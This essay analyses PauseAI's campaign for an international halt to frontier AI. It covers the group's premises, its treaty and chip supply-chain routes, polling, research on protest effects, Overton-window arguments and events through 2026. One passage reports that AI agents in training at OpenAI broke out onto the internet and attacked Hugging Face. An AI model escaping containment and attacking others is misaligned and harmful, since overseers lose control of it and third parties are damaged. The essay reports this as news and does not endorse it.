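# PauseAI's theory of change: public pressure, the Overton window and whether a pause can be enforced

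## PauseAI's plan for a pause and how it changed from 2023 to 2026

PauseAI is an international campaign group that wants governments to halt development of the most capable AI systems. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur, founded it in 2023. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* describes it as a network of local organisations, and by mid-2026 it had national groups in more than fifteen countries.

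PauseAI uses "pause" to mean an international halt to training frontier AI, with no set end date, until people know how to make it safe and keep it under democratic control. Campaigners and companies use "frontier AI" for the most capable general-purpose models of their day, currently those of firms such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. PauseAI called the pause "temporary" until September 2025, when it dropped the word because some supporters thought it implied that the safety problem would soon be solved (PauseAI, 2025).

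PauseAI US is a separate organisation from PauseAI. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) identifies Holly Elmore as its founder and executive director. A former animal welfare activist, she set it up after the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published a March 2023 open letter asking AI companies to pause for six months.

### Five premises and two routes

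A "theory of change" is an organisation's step-by-step account of how its activities will bring about its goal. PauseAI has a web page with that title, but the fullest account is *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, a mid-2026 essay by Matilda da Rui and Maxime Fournes, PauseAI's chief executive. Together, the two texts rest on five premises.

1. Competition keeps any company or country from stopping alone. The company with the best model can charge the most for it, and the country in the lead gains economic and strategic power.
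2. The public is already worried. PauseAI holds that most people want AI development to slow down, which leaves it with the job of organising opinion more than creating it.
3. Organised worry changes what politicians can afford to do. A legislator who privately agrees will stay passive until enough voters visibly care.
4. Governments that want a pause can enforce it, because training frontier AI takes specialised chips and very few companies can make them.
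5. Few others do this work, so extra money and effort count for much. Da Rui and Fournes know of no other group building a worldwide movement for a pause.

The claim about neglect has a different purpose from the others, which is to help people decide where to put money or time. It could be true even of a hopeless plan, because hopelessness is one reason few people take up a cause.

The 2026 text of PauseAI's *Theory of Change* derives two routes to a pause from these premises. The first is a treaty, which a few countries would start negotiating, others would join, and all would sign at a summit. PauseAI cites as precedents the bans on blinding laser weapons and on CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. The second is to stop the supply of AI chips. Nvidia designs nearly all the chips used for training, TSMC manufactures them, and TSMC depends on machines from the Dutch company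 ASML. PauseAI argues that if any of the three stopped, the whole industry would stop too, so volunteers should lobby these companies and the governments with leverage over them.

The supply-chain route conflicts somewhat with the premise about competition, since it asks a single company, ASML, to act alone, which PauseAI expects no company to do. The two are partly compatible because ASML sells machines and is not racing to build a model, so it would not be giving a rival lab the lead, though it would still be turning away business.

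### From a chat server to a federation

Meindertsma began with a server on Discord, a chat platform, and a weekly group call. Individual volunteers, most of whom had never organised anything before, then started groups in their own countries, handing out flyers or writing to politicians. Only a handful of people came to the first protest, in May 2023. A small turnout was acceptable under the plan at the time, because PauseAI wanted protests to bring press coverage and recruits, and it thought that because the subject was so new, "even small protests can get very good media coverage". Any volunteer could also lobby by emailing a politician, asking for a meeting and urging a treaty. PauseAI expected a treaty to begin at a summit, so summits were obvious places to protest, and it counts a protest at the Bletchley Park AI summit of November 2023 among its early milestones.

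A Dutch foundation has been behind the campaign since February 2024, according to PauseAI's *Legal Information*, but later that year PauseAI still consisted almost entirely of volunteers, organised into teams on its Discord server. Relying on volunteers made it fragile. Da Rui and Fournes compare its early growth to a random walk, because local groups sometimes collapsed when one or two active members moved away.

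In 2025 PauseAI shifted its emphasis to training organisers. More than fifty people came to the first PauseCon, a weekend conference in London that June, for talks and for workshops on organising and activism. These volunteers were meant to go home and train others, a method da Rui and Fournes call recursive organising. In Germany, for example, a volunteer travels to a new city to help a local leader run the first event, and the national chapter then supplies topics for meetings and keeps the group going if its leader has to leave. By September 2025 PauseAI had more than 600 members and chapters in 13 countries, and its British chapter had just got about sixty politicians to sign an open letter to Google DeepMind. A grant from the Future of Life Institute allowed PauseAI to advertise four paid posts, including a policy director.

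The larger change came in December, when PauseAI's *Meet our new CEO, Maxime Fournes* announced that Fournes, a former machine-learning engineer who had led the French chapter, would run the international organisation. Meindertsma became chair of the board. Until then, a leadership team of about twenty had set the direction, with different members attending each meeting. A small paid executive team took over that role, advised by a council of senior volunteers and chapter leads.

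PauseAI also became a federation. Under the charter that PauseAI (2026) adopted in March, local groups and chapters share a mission, values and a message, but otherwise run their own work. Chapters use the PauseAI name under a licence that the international organisation can revoke. The international organisation also plans to take ownership of the web domains and social media accounts that chapters depend on, but had not finished doing so by mid-2026.

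PauseAI adopted this structure because it fears that its message will drift as fast growth brings in people with other aims. It has some evidence that this is happening. In the discussion under the essay by da Rui and Fournes, a founding director of PauseAI Australia guessed that about half of the people who join care much less about human extinction than about other grievances against AI. It is unknown whether a revocable licence can keep such a membership to one message. The most visible successes of early 2026, including a London march of about 300 people, were mostly planned before the reorganisation, and da Rui and Fournes concede that they cannot yet trace any effect of the new structure.

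### From missing information to missing incentives

PauseAI's view of the obstacles to a pause changed over the same years. The version of its *Theory of Change* online by October 2024 gave a lack of urgency as the main obstacle. It said the public and politicians underestimated both the danger and the speed of progress. It discussed competition separately, as the reason a pause had to be international. The 2026 version lists competition first among the obstacles and adds that politicians who did understand the risks "might still not want to slow down AI development". PauseAI also cut a section advising volunteers to defer to experts, use simple language and show their emotions. It kept both the treaty and supply-chain routes to a pause, and did not change the wording of the supply-chain route. The treaty route now includes convincing politicians to start negotiations, which requires public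 awareness, public support and finally a feeling of responsibility among the politicians themselves.

The change to the list of obstacles is small, but it implies a different remedy. A briefing can inform a politician who does not know about a danger, but one who already knows, and whose country profits from the race, needs a reason to act against that profit. The 2026 page only partly reflects this change, because its paragraph on lobbying still gives "a lack of information" as the core problem to solve.

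Da Rui and Fournes complete this shift by making it PauseAI's task to build a constituency, meaning voters whom politicians can see, count and expect to remember the issue at an election. They imagine a member of the European Parliament who hears an excellent briefing on AI risk and believes it, but does nothing because no voter has ever raised the subject with her. Once a constituency exists, they argue, it becomes easier for sympathetic leaders to act. As more countries adopt controls, staying out becomes harder for the rest, and when a shocking event creates a brief opportunity, a treaty becomes achievable. The essay divides this process into five conditions, which do not appear on the theory-of-change page, and identifies who or what is meant to bring about each one.

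| Condition for a pause | Main supplier, according to da Rui and Fournes |
|---|---|
| 1. A public mandate so visible that leaders gain by signing | PauseAI |
| 2. Agreement among elites that pausing is the responsible position | Experts and policy organisations |
| 3. Enough political will in several major powers to make refusal unattractive | PauseAI |
| 4. A technical and legal framework ready for use | Policy organisations and experts |
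| 5. The capacity to turn a sudden event into political action | PauseAI |

Political will in the major powers looks like the hardest of PauseAI's three conditions to meet. A treaty needs the United States and China above all. PauseAI has no organised presence anywhere in Asia, according to the essay, and it does not control the best-known US group carrying its name.

The supply-chain route is less prominent in this version of the plan. Da Rui and Fournes describe the end state as a treaty with verification and a standing body to enforce it, and they say that PauseAI asks for "a binding international treaty, never a unilateral pause". They use "unilateral" to mean the West stopping while China continues, whereas the web page uses it for one chip company stopping everybody, which it calls "a unilateral supply-chain pause". Street protests also still demand a treaty. Boero (2026), in *Une marche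 pour arrêter la course l'IA va traverser Paris*, reported that the French chapter had called a march for one on 14 November 2026, from the American embassy in Paris to the Chinese one.

### Change Agent or Rebel

PauseAI explains why it leaves two of the conditions to others by drawing on Bill Moyer, an American movement strategist who argued that lasting movements need four roles filled at once. The Citizen treats the concern as normal and legitimate. Da Rui and Fournes put worried members of the public in this role, along with science communicators and scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The Reformer works inside institutions, as ControlAI and other policy groups do when they brief legislators and draft proposals. The Rebel forces an issue onto the agenda through defiance. The Change Agent organises ordinary citizens and gradually wins over the majority.

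PauseAI calls itself a Change Agent in Moyer's scheme, though most people would probably call a group that marches past AI companies' offices a Rebel. Da Rui and Fournes argue that its protests are meant to show how many people care and how seriously, and PauseAI wants them to look mainstream. They worry that parts of the industry are already portraying local opponents of data centres as saboteurs, and that a Change Agent mistaken for a Rebel would lose credibility and make ordinary people warier of voicing concern. They treat Moyer's scheme as a practitioner's rule of thumb and offer no evidence that movements do better when each group keeps to one role.

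PauseAI US has tested this self-image more than any opponent has. Elmore publicly condemns people who work for AI companies, and sometimes people in AI safety who associate with them. In a comment under the essay, a colleague at PauseAI US defended this as a needed counterweight to the praise people receive for joining such companies. Around the start of September 2026, according to *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*, PauseAI's chief executive emailed supporters to say that it no longer endorsed the current leadership of PauseAI US. The chief executive accepted criticism of harmful actions but ruled out attacks on people's character as incompatible with nonviolence. Several commenters found that reasoning absurd, since people ordinarily judge character by actions. The practical case for the break is stronger, because one commenter had hesitated to join the British chapter, believing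 that PauseAI endorsed Elmore's approach. That was an easy mistake to make, since PauseAI listed Elmore among the heads of its national chapters.

The two organisations also differ over what the demand for a pause is for. On its fundraising page, *PauseAI US*, the American group says it expects to do most of its good by making more moderate safety measures possible, whether or not there is ever a treaty. Da Rui and Fournes call the pause an instrument for preventing catastrophe and write that "if a better lever for preventing catastrophe emerged, we would back it." In replies to readers, Fournes called the constituency the real product, useful also for winning red lines, verification or an international AI agency. The movement campaigns for a pause because it needs one clear demand, and because a precise demand makes the movement harder for other political actors to capture. But that precision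 also makes it harder for the leadership to change the demand. People who joined an organisation called PauseAI to get a pause may not support a different approach, and the federation's rules exist to keep the message from changing.

### "Into the endgame"

PauseAI's *Core messaging and talking points* (2026), a guide for spokespeople, told volunteers to begin with what people already see, such as AI writing emails, and to say that "we may have less than a decade". By August, the organisation's message had become more urgent. PauseAI's *Into the endgame* (2026), an open letter from its leader, responded to news that AI agents in training at OpenAI had twice broken out onto the internet and had attacked another company, Hugging Face. The letter predicts that the next generation of models will probably bring a loss of control or a large-scale catastrophe. It urges employees of AI companies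 to quit and blow the whistle, and assures them that PauseAI has no interest in punishing them.

Its harshest passage concerns empirical alignment research, which uses experiments to study how to make AI models behave as their developers intend. The letter calls this work "a complete failure as a field", tells researchers to leave it immediately and tells funders to move their money "wholesale" to policy, treaty and advocacy work. It argues that the research makes AI companies look safe, sustains false hope that the problem can be solved in time, and speeds up the development of more capable systems. The OpenAI incident is good evidence that one leading company could not control its own agents, but much weaker evidence that alignment research made matters worse, and the letter offers little other evidence for that claim.

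The demand also changes what PauseAI asks of donors. Two months earlier, da Rui and Fournes had listed "crowding out" among the ways their movement could do harm, and had promised to watch whether its funding came from the same pool as other valuable work. They wanted to attract money that would not otherwise go to AI safety. In the August letter, PauseAI asks for money that already goes to AI safety, which is consistent with the earlier promise only if empirical alignment research is worth as little as PauseAI claims.

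## How public worry is meant to become political pressure

Polls support PauseAI's premise that the public is already worried, although the figures it favours come from questions about milder proposals than its own. The polls give less support to its premise that organised public worry will influence politicians.

### What people told pollsters

PauseAI's *The Feasibility of a Pause* answers the charge that a pause is extreme by citing public support. It says that "almost 70%" of the public supports a pause on AI development and that more than 60% supports an international treaty to ban AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most things people can).

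The first number matches two American surveys from 2023. YouGov asked 20,810 adults about a six-month pause on "some kinds of AI development", and 69% supported it. The question mentioned that a thousand technology leaders had signed a letter calling for a pause because of "profound risks to society and humanity", which may have led some people to say yes. The Sentience Institute, a research group, got 69.1% for nearly the same proposal, according to PauseAI's *Polls & surveys on AI governance, safety and risks*. When Rethink Priorities, another research group, put a more neutral question to 2,444 American adults, 51% were in favour and 25% against, which is still two to one. But PauseAI wants a halt with no end date, and someone who would accept six months might well reject that.

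The treaty figure matches a YouGov survey in which over 60% of British adults backed a treaty with a global ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Support was lower in the United States, one of the two countries whose consent matters most. When the AI Policy Institute, a US advocacy group, asked Americans about a treaty banning any "smarter-than-human" AI, 49% were in favour and 20% were against.

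More recent polls show growing concern, mostly about more immediate issues than extinction. In *One issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms*, Ramakrishnan and Sanders (2026) reported that 53% of Americans were extremely or very concerned about AI's environmental impact, up from 41% a year earlier. *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (EconoTimes, 2026) cited another poll in which 72% opposed an AI data centre in their community. In a survey for the Future of Life Institute, 37% of American adults were concerned that AI could end the human race.

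Concern and support both differ from salience, which is how much weight people give an issue when they vote. In the same year as the pause polls, fewer than 1% of Americans called AI the most important political issue, according to AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023). Three years later the figure had hardly moved. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cited an October poll by the *New York Times* and Siena that let voters name any issue. Less than 0.5% named AI or data centres as the most important issue in deciding their vote, against 22% for the economy. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 3% picked AI as the most important problem facing the country.

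Out of a thousand Americans, about 510 would support a pause, 250 would oppose it, and fewer than five would name AI or data centres as the main issue deciding their vote. A candidate can therefore disappoint nearly all of the pause's supporters without losing many votes.

Polls that ask people for their top issue understate an issue's weight, because each person can give only one answer. In battleground states, under 1% of respondents named AI, but it still ranked above crime, gun policy and racism. Brad Carson, who leads a network of campaign groups that back AI safety, argues that politics is about "stitching together intense voters", even when they are a small fraction of the electorate. In a House race with 250,000 votes cast, half of one percent is 1,250 people, enough to decide a very close race if they all want the same thing. They probably don't, since the figure includes both people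 who fear extinction and people who fear a higher electricity bill.

### AI in the November 2026 midterms

The US midterm elections on 3 November gave Democrats large majorities in both houses of Congress. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) judged that AI had not decided people's votes, except in certain local races and ballot measures. The Republican pollster Brent Buchanan called AI "literally the bottom option", at 1% of what drove people's votes, according to *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026). In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about four in ten voters named the economy as the top issue and three in ten named the state of democracy.

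Voters were hostile to data centres, however, when they voted on them directly. Mills counted 41 local contests, and the side opposing development won 40 of them. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centres and rejected 13 that would have helped them get built. The law professor Nathaniel Persily saw little difference between Democrats and Republicans in the places that voted for restrictions.

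Some analysts give AI more credit for the national result. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the Democrats' victories "at least partly" to voter anxiety about AI and tech. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, thought AI had contributed to issues that did determine votes, such as the economy and corruption. In Ohio, a CBS News exit poll (2026) found that opponents of local data centres voted for Sherrod Brown, the Democrat who won the Senate seat, though many may have preferred him anyway. Campaigns behaved as if AI moved votes. Hashim and colleagues noted that the Democrats' House campaign committee raised AI and data centres in its suggested messaging for almost half of the key battleground races, and that an advertisement in Montana featured a safety researcher warning of human extinction.

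These readings are compatible with Buchanan's 1%, since a voter who tells a pollster "the economy" may be thinking of a job that AI threatens. But it is hard to find a constituency for a pause in any of this. People can vote directly on a building in their own town through a local ballot measure, but nobody votes on a distant treaty on frontier AI. Andrew Mamo, a communications adviser who worked on several campaigns, heard from voters who "weren't really mad about any one very specific thing" about AI and felt that the world was slipping out of their control. He also cautioned against treating opposition to data centres as a national mandate.

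The election may still change AI policy a good deal. Hashim expects Congress to pass a bill in early 2027 requiring the most powerful models to be tested and approved, though the president would have to sign it. The law firms WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), and Morrison Foerster, in *What a Democratic Congress Means for Oversight in 2027* (2026), told clients to prepare for more congressional scrutiny. If Hashim is right, an election that voters decided mainly on other issues will produce the strongest American law on frontier AI.

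### Voters whom politicians can count

PauseAI's remedy for low salience is organisation. Its main first-hand evidence is a remark by Saskia Bricmont, a Belgian Green member of the European Parliament, at the conference PauseAI held at the Parliament in February 2026. Da Rui and Fournes give two versions of the remark. In their summary, an unnamed member agreed with them "but could not act without public support". Later they name Bricmont and write that she agreed and "asked for more public support". The first version would be real evidence for the theory, but the second is weaker because friendly politicians tend to say such things to campaigners at their own events.

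Fournes, who once worked in quantitative finance, adds that politicians also hold back because they fear being wrong alone, and that a visible movement gives them company. Fund managers have the same fear, because they will keep their clients after a loss that everyone else shares but not after losing money alone. This seems to me the more promising mechanism for a group of PauseAI's size, because a few dozen respected people could provide that company long before the movement could threaten anyone's seat.

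Da Rui and Fournes judge what makes politicians take notice using a test from the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that movements impress those in power by showing worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. Worthiness means respectability, which a movement can show by having clergy or professors join a march. A shared demand shows unity, and a headcount or petition shows numbers. People show commitment by giving something up, even just a free Saturday. In PauseAI's version, experienced volunteers who meet politicians supply the worthiness, and the single demand for a pause supplies the unity. Protests and email campaigns are meant to show numbers and commitment.

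In early 2026, PauseAI introduced an email tool called Activoice, which lets a supporter send a personalised message to a representative in under a minute. Da Rui and Fournes argue that mass letters count because the writers took the time to work out whom to contact and what to say. But Activoice does most of this work, so each message shows less commitment, and PauseAI needs more messages to compensate. The first coordinated campaign, around an AI summit in India, produced thousands of emails across fourteen countries, probably hundreds per country.

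Hundreds of people may be enough to get noticed where nobody else is writing to politicians. One founder of PauseAI Australia spent about six hours on a first email to a politician and got a meeting, where the politician's staff said that no constituent had ever raised AI with them. In Tasmania, a volunteer was offered a meeting after sending a single letter. These anecdotes suggest that being heard takes little effort, though a meeting is still far from a vote in parliament.

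### Whether protest moves votes

A popular cause draws both crowds and votes, so researchers who study protest have to separate its effects from the popularity of the cause. In *Do Political Protests Matter?* (2013), Madestam, Shoag, Veuger and colleagues used the weather to do this. The Tea Party, a conservative movement against taxes and government spending, held rallies across the United States on 15 April 2009, and the researchers compared areas that had been equally likely to get rain that day. Where it stayed dry, the rallies were bigger and the local movement was stronger afterwards. Republicans also won more votes in those areas in 2010, well over one extra vote for each extra protester, and sitting members of Congress voted more conservatively.

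In *Agenda Seeding* (2020), Wasow studied Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972. In counties near nonviolent protests, the Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6 to 2.5%. Using differences in rainfall, Wasow estimated that violent protests moved white voters towards the Republicans by 1.5 to 7.9% in 1968, probably enough to tip the election. Wasow attributes this difference to press coverage, which focused on civil rights when peaceful marchers met repression and on crime and disorder when protesters turned violent.

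These movements are famous partly because they succeeded. In *Social Movements and Public Opinion in the United States*, Gethin and Pons (2024) studied fourteen American movements from 2017 to 2022, successful or not. Protests prompted a lot of online activity but barely changed attitudes or votes. The only exception was the wave of Black Lives Matter protests after the killing of George Floyd in May 2020.

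That last result is probably the best guide to what a typical protest achieves, and it is discouraging for PauseAI. The Tea Party brought out several hundred thousand people on one day, and they had a party to vote for, whereas PauseAI is nonpartisan and its largest march drew about 300. Civil rights marchers could point to an injustice that viewers saw on television, while the danger PauseAI warns of is technical and mostly in the future. Two findings may still apply to PauseAI. Wasow's supports its insistence on nonviolence, and the Tea Party study suggests that a well-attended first event can leave stronger local groups behind, which is close to what PauseAI hopes its own events will do. Nobody could repeat the rainfall test on AI marches yet, because a few hundred people in London would be too few to have a detectable effect on election results.

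### A letter, a conference and a march

PauseAI's most concrete result concerns Google DeepMind. In August 2025 its British chapter published an open letter, signed by 60 UK politicians, which accused the company of breaking its safety commitments. *Time*'s article on the letter established that the company had not given the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, access to Gemini 2.5 Pro before release. A couple of months later, Google gave the institute early access to its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro. Da Rui and Fournes call this notable but do not claim credit for it. The timing is consistent with the letter having had an effect, but the institute could have secured the access by itself. Early testing also asks much less of a company than a halt would.

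The letter also gave the chapter contacts in Parliament. Several signatories spoke in a debate on AI safety that the chapter helped to organise that December, and one MP, Iqbal Mohamed, later tabled an amendment to a cyber security bill that the chapter had proposed. This is ordinary lobbying by a small group with a few sympathetic legislators, and it didn't require mass public support.

The Brussels conference followed in February 2026. Ondřej Kolář, a Czech member of the European Parliament (MEP), co-hosted it, and eight MEPs attended. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave the keynote. Da Rui and Fournes say the conference led Brando Benifei, one of the lead negotiators of the EU's AI Act, to suggest extending the Act's code of practice towards conditional limits on development above certain capability thresholds. The British chapter, which ran the event, recalled a more modest suggestion,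 that the code could cover AI systems that companies use internally. Neither suggestion is a pause, though the first would be a step towards one.

Later that month about 300 people marched in London from OpenAI's offices to those of Google DeepMind and Meta. PauseAI organised the march with groups that focus on AI's present-day harms, and it ended in a citizens' assembly. According to da Rui and Fournes, people who had come because of current harms "converged on the pause ask of their own accord". An attendee denied this in the comments under their essay. The attendee wrote that people sat at tables of about eight and shared their worries, and someone from each table read out a list. Extinction appeared on several lists because some people had arrived believing in it. The organisers had agreed on the demand for a pause before the march.

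The same attendee complained that PauseAI's speaker never mentioned extinction. The dispute matters because the assembly was PauseAI's best evidence that people with other grievances come to support a pause when they discuss it. Without that evidence, the march shows only that a coalition can draw a crowd, and one organiser said PauseAI and its main partner supplied equal numbers. In Tilly's terms, the coalition gained numbers but lost some unity.

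### The "Fable ban"

A commenter from CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, doubted that politicians need a constituency. The commenter cited the "Fable ban" of June 2026, which they said happened without visible public pressure.

On 12 June, the US government used its export control powers to order Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Tom's Guide's *Anthropic 'abruptly disables' Fable 5 and Mythos 5 following US government order* reports that the order covered "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States", including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. More than fifty security leaders signed a letter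 warning that the curbs would hinder the repair of software flaws, and the government later lifted the controls, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Prompted to Take Down Access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The order restricted who could use two finished models but did not prevent the training of new ones.

Fournes conceded in reply that politicians sometimes act without a constituency. Fournes's narrower claim is that a lasting, binding and international pause needs one, because it would hurt a powerful industry and conflict with governments' wish to stay ahead. Fournes added that when one executive acts overnight without public backing, another can reverse the decision just as quickly. The lifting of the controls supports this point.

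The objection still has some force. A government that saw a security threat cut off foreigners' access to two leading models in one evening, which public campaigning had not achieved. Anthropic's warnings may have helped, since it had called Mythos too dangerous for broad release. The cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus thought that a company that keeps comparing its product to a weapon should expect some government to believe it eventually (Fortune, 2026). Da Rui and Fournes also admit that earlier international moratoria, such as the one on human cloning, came about without a strong constituency. They argue that AI is different because much more money and power are at stake. This is plausible, but it leaves them without a precedent for the kind of campaign they are building.

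### Pressure far from Washington and Beijing

Another commenter thought PauseAI's strategy was close to the best available but had not donated because PauseAI operates in neither the United States nor China. The commenter guessed that a treaty would be about three times as likely to go through if it started with American policymakers rather than Australian ones, but admitted having no evidence for that number.

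Volunteers from PauseAI Australia replied that Australia has some influence on both the United States and China because it has good relations with the first and trades heavily with the second. One of them argued that countries outside the rivalry, such as Indonesia, Vietnam and Singapore, could propose terms that neither power would have to treat as surrender. Da Rui and Fournes make a related point about Britain, which convened the Bletchley Park summit. They also plan to open chapters in Asia if they can raise the money.

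A middle power can host a summit, but it is less clear that it can make either superpower sign an agreement. Public pressure in Canberra or Paris has to pass through two governments before it reaches the people who decide. PauseAI's own writing strengthens this objection. *The Feasibility of a Pause* argues that a ban in the United States alone, "and even just in California", would halt cutting-edge development, because China and the rest of the world are "pretty far behind". By that reasoning, a volunteer in Sacramento can do far more to bring about a pause than a volunteer in Europe.

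The Australian volunteers did not really dispute this. One of them, a maths teacher with no political connections, agreed that approaching American policymakers directly would be best but said Australians did not have that option. That is a good reason for an Australian to lobby in Australia. But donors can send their money anywhere, and the same volunteer conceded that the question was tricky for them.

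## The Overton window and the claim that advocacy is neglected

PauseAI needs politicians to call openly for a halt to AI development, but most politicians avoid positions outside the Overton window, the range of policies they can support in public without looking extreme. It is named after Joseph Overton, an American think-tank analyst who argued in the 1990s that politicians mostly stay inside the window and leave outsiders to move it.

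A policy can be popular and still lie outside the Overton window. In *Overton window shift amnesia*, Elmore recalls asking AI safety experts in Berkeley about a pause in 2023, just after polls had found that majorities supported one. They answered that a pause was almost impossible, and that the polls meant little because the issue was not salient.

How much voters appear to care about AI also depends on how pollsters ask. Hardly any voters named AI as their top issue before the midterms, but *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Voters like these probably accept politicians talking about AI but wouldn't punish them for staying silent.

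By June 2026 Elmore thought the Overton window was moving fast. Mitt Romney, a former Republican presidential candidate, had just called extinction risk from AI "our highest and most urgent national priority", which would have sounded eccentric three years earlier. Romney had already left the Senate, though, so he didn't risk losing votes by saying it. Elmore adds that people soon forget they found an idea strange, as many Americans have forgotten opposing same-sex marriage, so a pause may "feel impossible until it feels inevitable". That pattern fits the causes that succeeded, but many others that felt impossible never did.

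### Inside game and outside game

PauseAI's claims about the Overton window and the neglect of advocacy resemble the case for public advocacy that Elmore made in 2023. Before ChatGPT, most people dismissed AI risk as science fiction, so those who worried about it sought influence quietly, by taking jobs at AI companies or advising officials. Campaigners call this the "inside game". The "outside game" is pressure from people outside the institution they want to change, through protests, letters and public campaigns. Elmore argued that ChatGPT had brought AI risk into the Overton window, but the AI safety field still worked as it had before, so almost no one was playing the outside game. Elmore also argued that advocacy was cheap and could use people who had no talent for technical research.

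Elmore's model was the animal welfare movement, where the two games support each other. The Humane League negotiates welfare pledges with food companies and also protests against them, while more radical activists break into farms and film inside. Companies sign the pledges partly because the alternative is worse. Elmore expected public pressure to help people working inside AI policy in the same way. For example, AI companies would find it harder to refuse outside testers access to their models, and they would have to prove their products safe instead of leaving critics to prove them dangerous.

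The analogy works better for testing than for a pause. A food company can stop using cages and still sell eggs, but a pause would stop an AI company from building its next product. This fits PauseAI US's view that it will do most of its good by making moderate measures possible.

Elmore's position has since gained support. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, written after a March protest outside Anthropic's office, argued that a broader base of supporters may be the only way for the field to get what it wants.

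### Whether a bold demand helps the moderates

Elmore also claimed that asking for a pause makes milder proposals look reasonable. Sociologists use the term "radical flank effect" for the way a movement's more demanding wing raises or lowers support for its moderates.

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments with 2,772 people, one about animal rights and the other about climate. Participants read about a moderate group and another faction of the same movement, whose tactics and aims the researchers varied. Support for the moderate group rose when the other faction used radical tactics, such as destroying property. Participants saw the moderates as less radical by comparison, although their description had not changed, and identified with them more. Radical aims did not have this effect.

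PauseAI has a bold agenda and mild tactics, so the experiment gives its version of the claim little support. But the experiment measured how people felt about organisations, and a legislator choosing between bills may react differently. PauseAI could still gain from another group's radical tactics. Extinction Rebellion, a climate group known for blocking roads, led hundreds of people through London on 5 December 2026 to demand AI regulation and a halt to data centre expansion, according to *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026). If it also uses disruptive tactics over AI, PauseAI may start to look like the moderate group.

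Extinction Rebellion's climate campaign, which defenders of bold demands often cite, may have helped Britain adopt its net-zero target, but it cannot have started the process. In October 2018, shortly before the group launched, ministers asked their climate advisers for a net-zero date. Extinction Rebellion called for net-zero emissions by 2025, and in 2019 Parliament legislated for 2050.

### The case that "pause" is bad politics

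Some people who share PauseAI's fears think it has chosen the wrong demand. Rethink Priorities found that 70% of American adults wanted AI regulated in the way the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, well above the share that supported a pause. Critics point to housing, where planning rules have held back construction for decades without anyone having to campaign against building in general. A rule requiring companies to prove a powerful model safe before releasing it might halt development as effectively as a pause if nobody can supply the proof.

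PauseAI's supporters reply that builders are much weaker than AI companies and that no government thinks it is in a housing race with China. They also worry that a modest law would persuade the public that the problem was solved.

Critics also object that calling for a pause uses up a group's political capital, because opponents can cite the demand to discredit everything else the group supports and say that it wants to destroy America's technological lead. For this reason, much of the AI safety field has asked US lawmakers only for reporting and transparency. That caution has given them limited protection. Supporters of SB 1047, a California safety bill that required far less than a pause, complained that opponents lied about it, and the governor vetoed it in 2024. If opponents will call even a modest bill extreme, a bolder demand does less political damage than the critics suppose.

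PauseAI's advocacy loses it some allies. Fournes wrote in the forum post *Crunch Time is Now. Drop Everything*, and in replies to readers on the same forum, that people like Yoshua Bengio deliberately keep their distance from that advocacy to protect a middle-ground position.

### Attacks on insiders and fear of the crowd

Elmore's public attacks on AI company staff and their associates follow from the 2023 argument. Elmore thought the inside game confuses the public, because few people expect someone to help build a dangerous technology to protect others from it. People who depend on the industry for a salary may also come to share its outlook. Some pause supporters go further and argue that moral stigma can deprive the industry of talent, money and status faster than any law could.

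The events of autumn 2026 make this strategy look risky, because employees of AI companies did the most to bring the danger to public attention. Stigma might push more of them to resign, but it might equally make them unwilling to side with the people who had been insulting them, and there is little evidence either way.

Other critics fear that a mass movement might turn against technology in general, or that a politician might take it over. In 2023 Elmore imagined Donald Trump saying he wanted to "Pause AI" and his opponents then starting to favour faster development. PauseAI's answer, besides its licences and its single demand, is to watch for early signs of trouble, such as press coverage that calls its members Luddites, and to break publicly with anyone who advocates violence. Da Rui and Fournes think the movement could recover from most such failures, but that an association with violence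 would be catastrophic unless PauseAI acted fast.

Two essays from November 2026 argue that this fear is exaggerated. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, objects to colleagues who treat the public as a "wild and crazy god one could awaken". In *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong*, garrison (2026) argues that a popular cause improves the image of the politician who adopts it, and that the cause itself loses nothing. The main example is Trump, who retreated on tariffs amid fierce partisan attacks because the tariffs were unpopular. This argument rests on one reading of a few recent episodes and covers only causes that are already popular, which probably include regulating AI companies but may not include an indefinite halt.

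### September 2026

The first large test of these ideas began inside the AI companies. In July 2026 more than 1,100 of their employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic who had earlier worked at OpenAI, announced he was leaving the industry. According to *We May Only Get One Chance To Stop AI* (Quoth the Raven, 2026), he considered Anthropic's safety efforts sincere but thought competition made restraint difficult without wider coordination. He warned that "by the end of next year things could be out of control already".

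*The AI Tipping Point* (Perrigo, 2026) credited the resignation with drawing public attention to AI safety. On the morning of Saturday 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the whole industry to slow down. *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026) recounts that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed by that night. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had publicly opposed a slowdown two days earlier.

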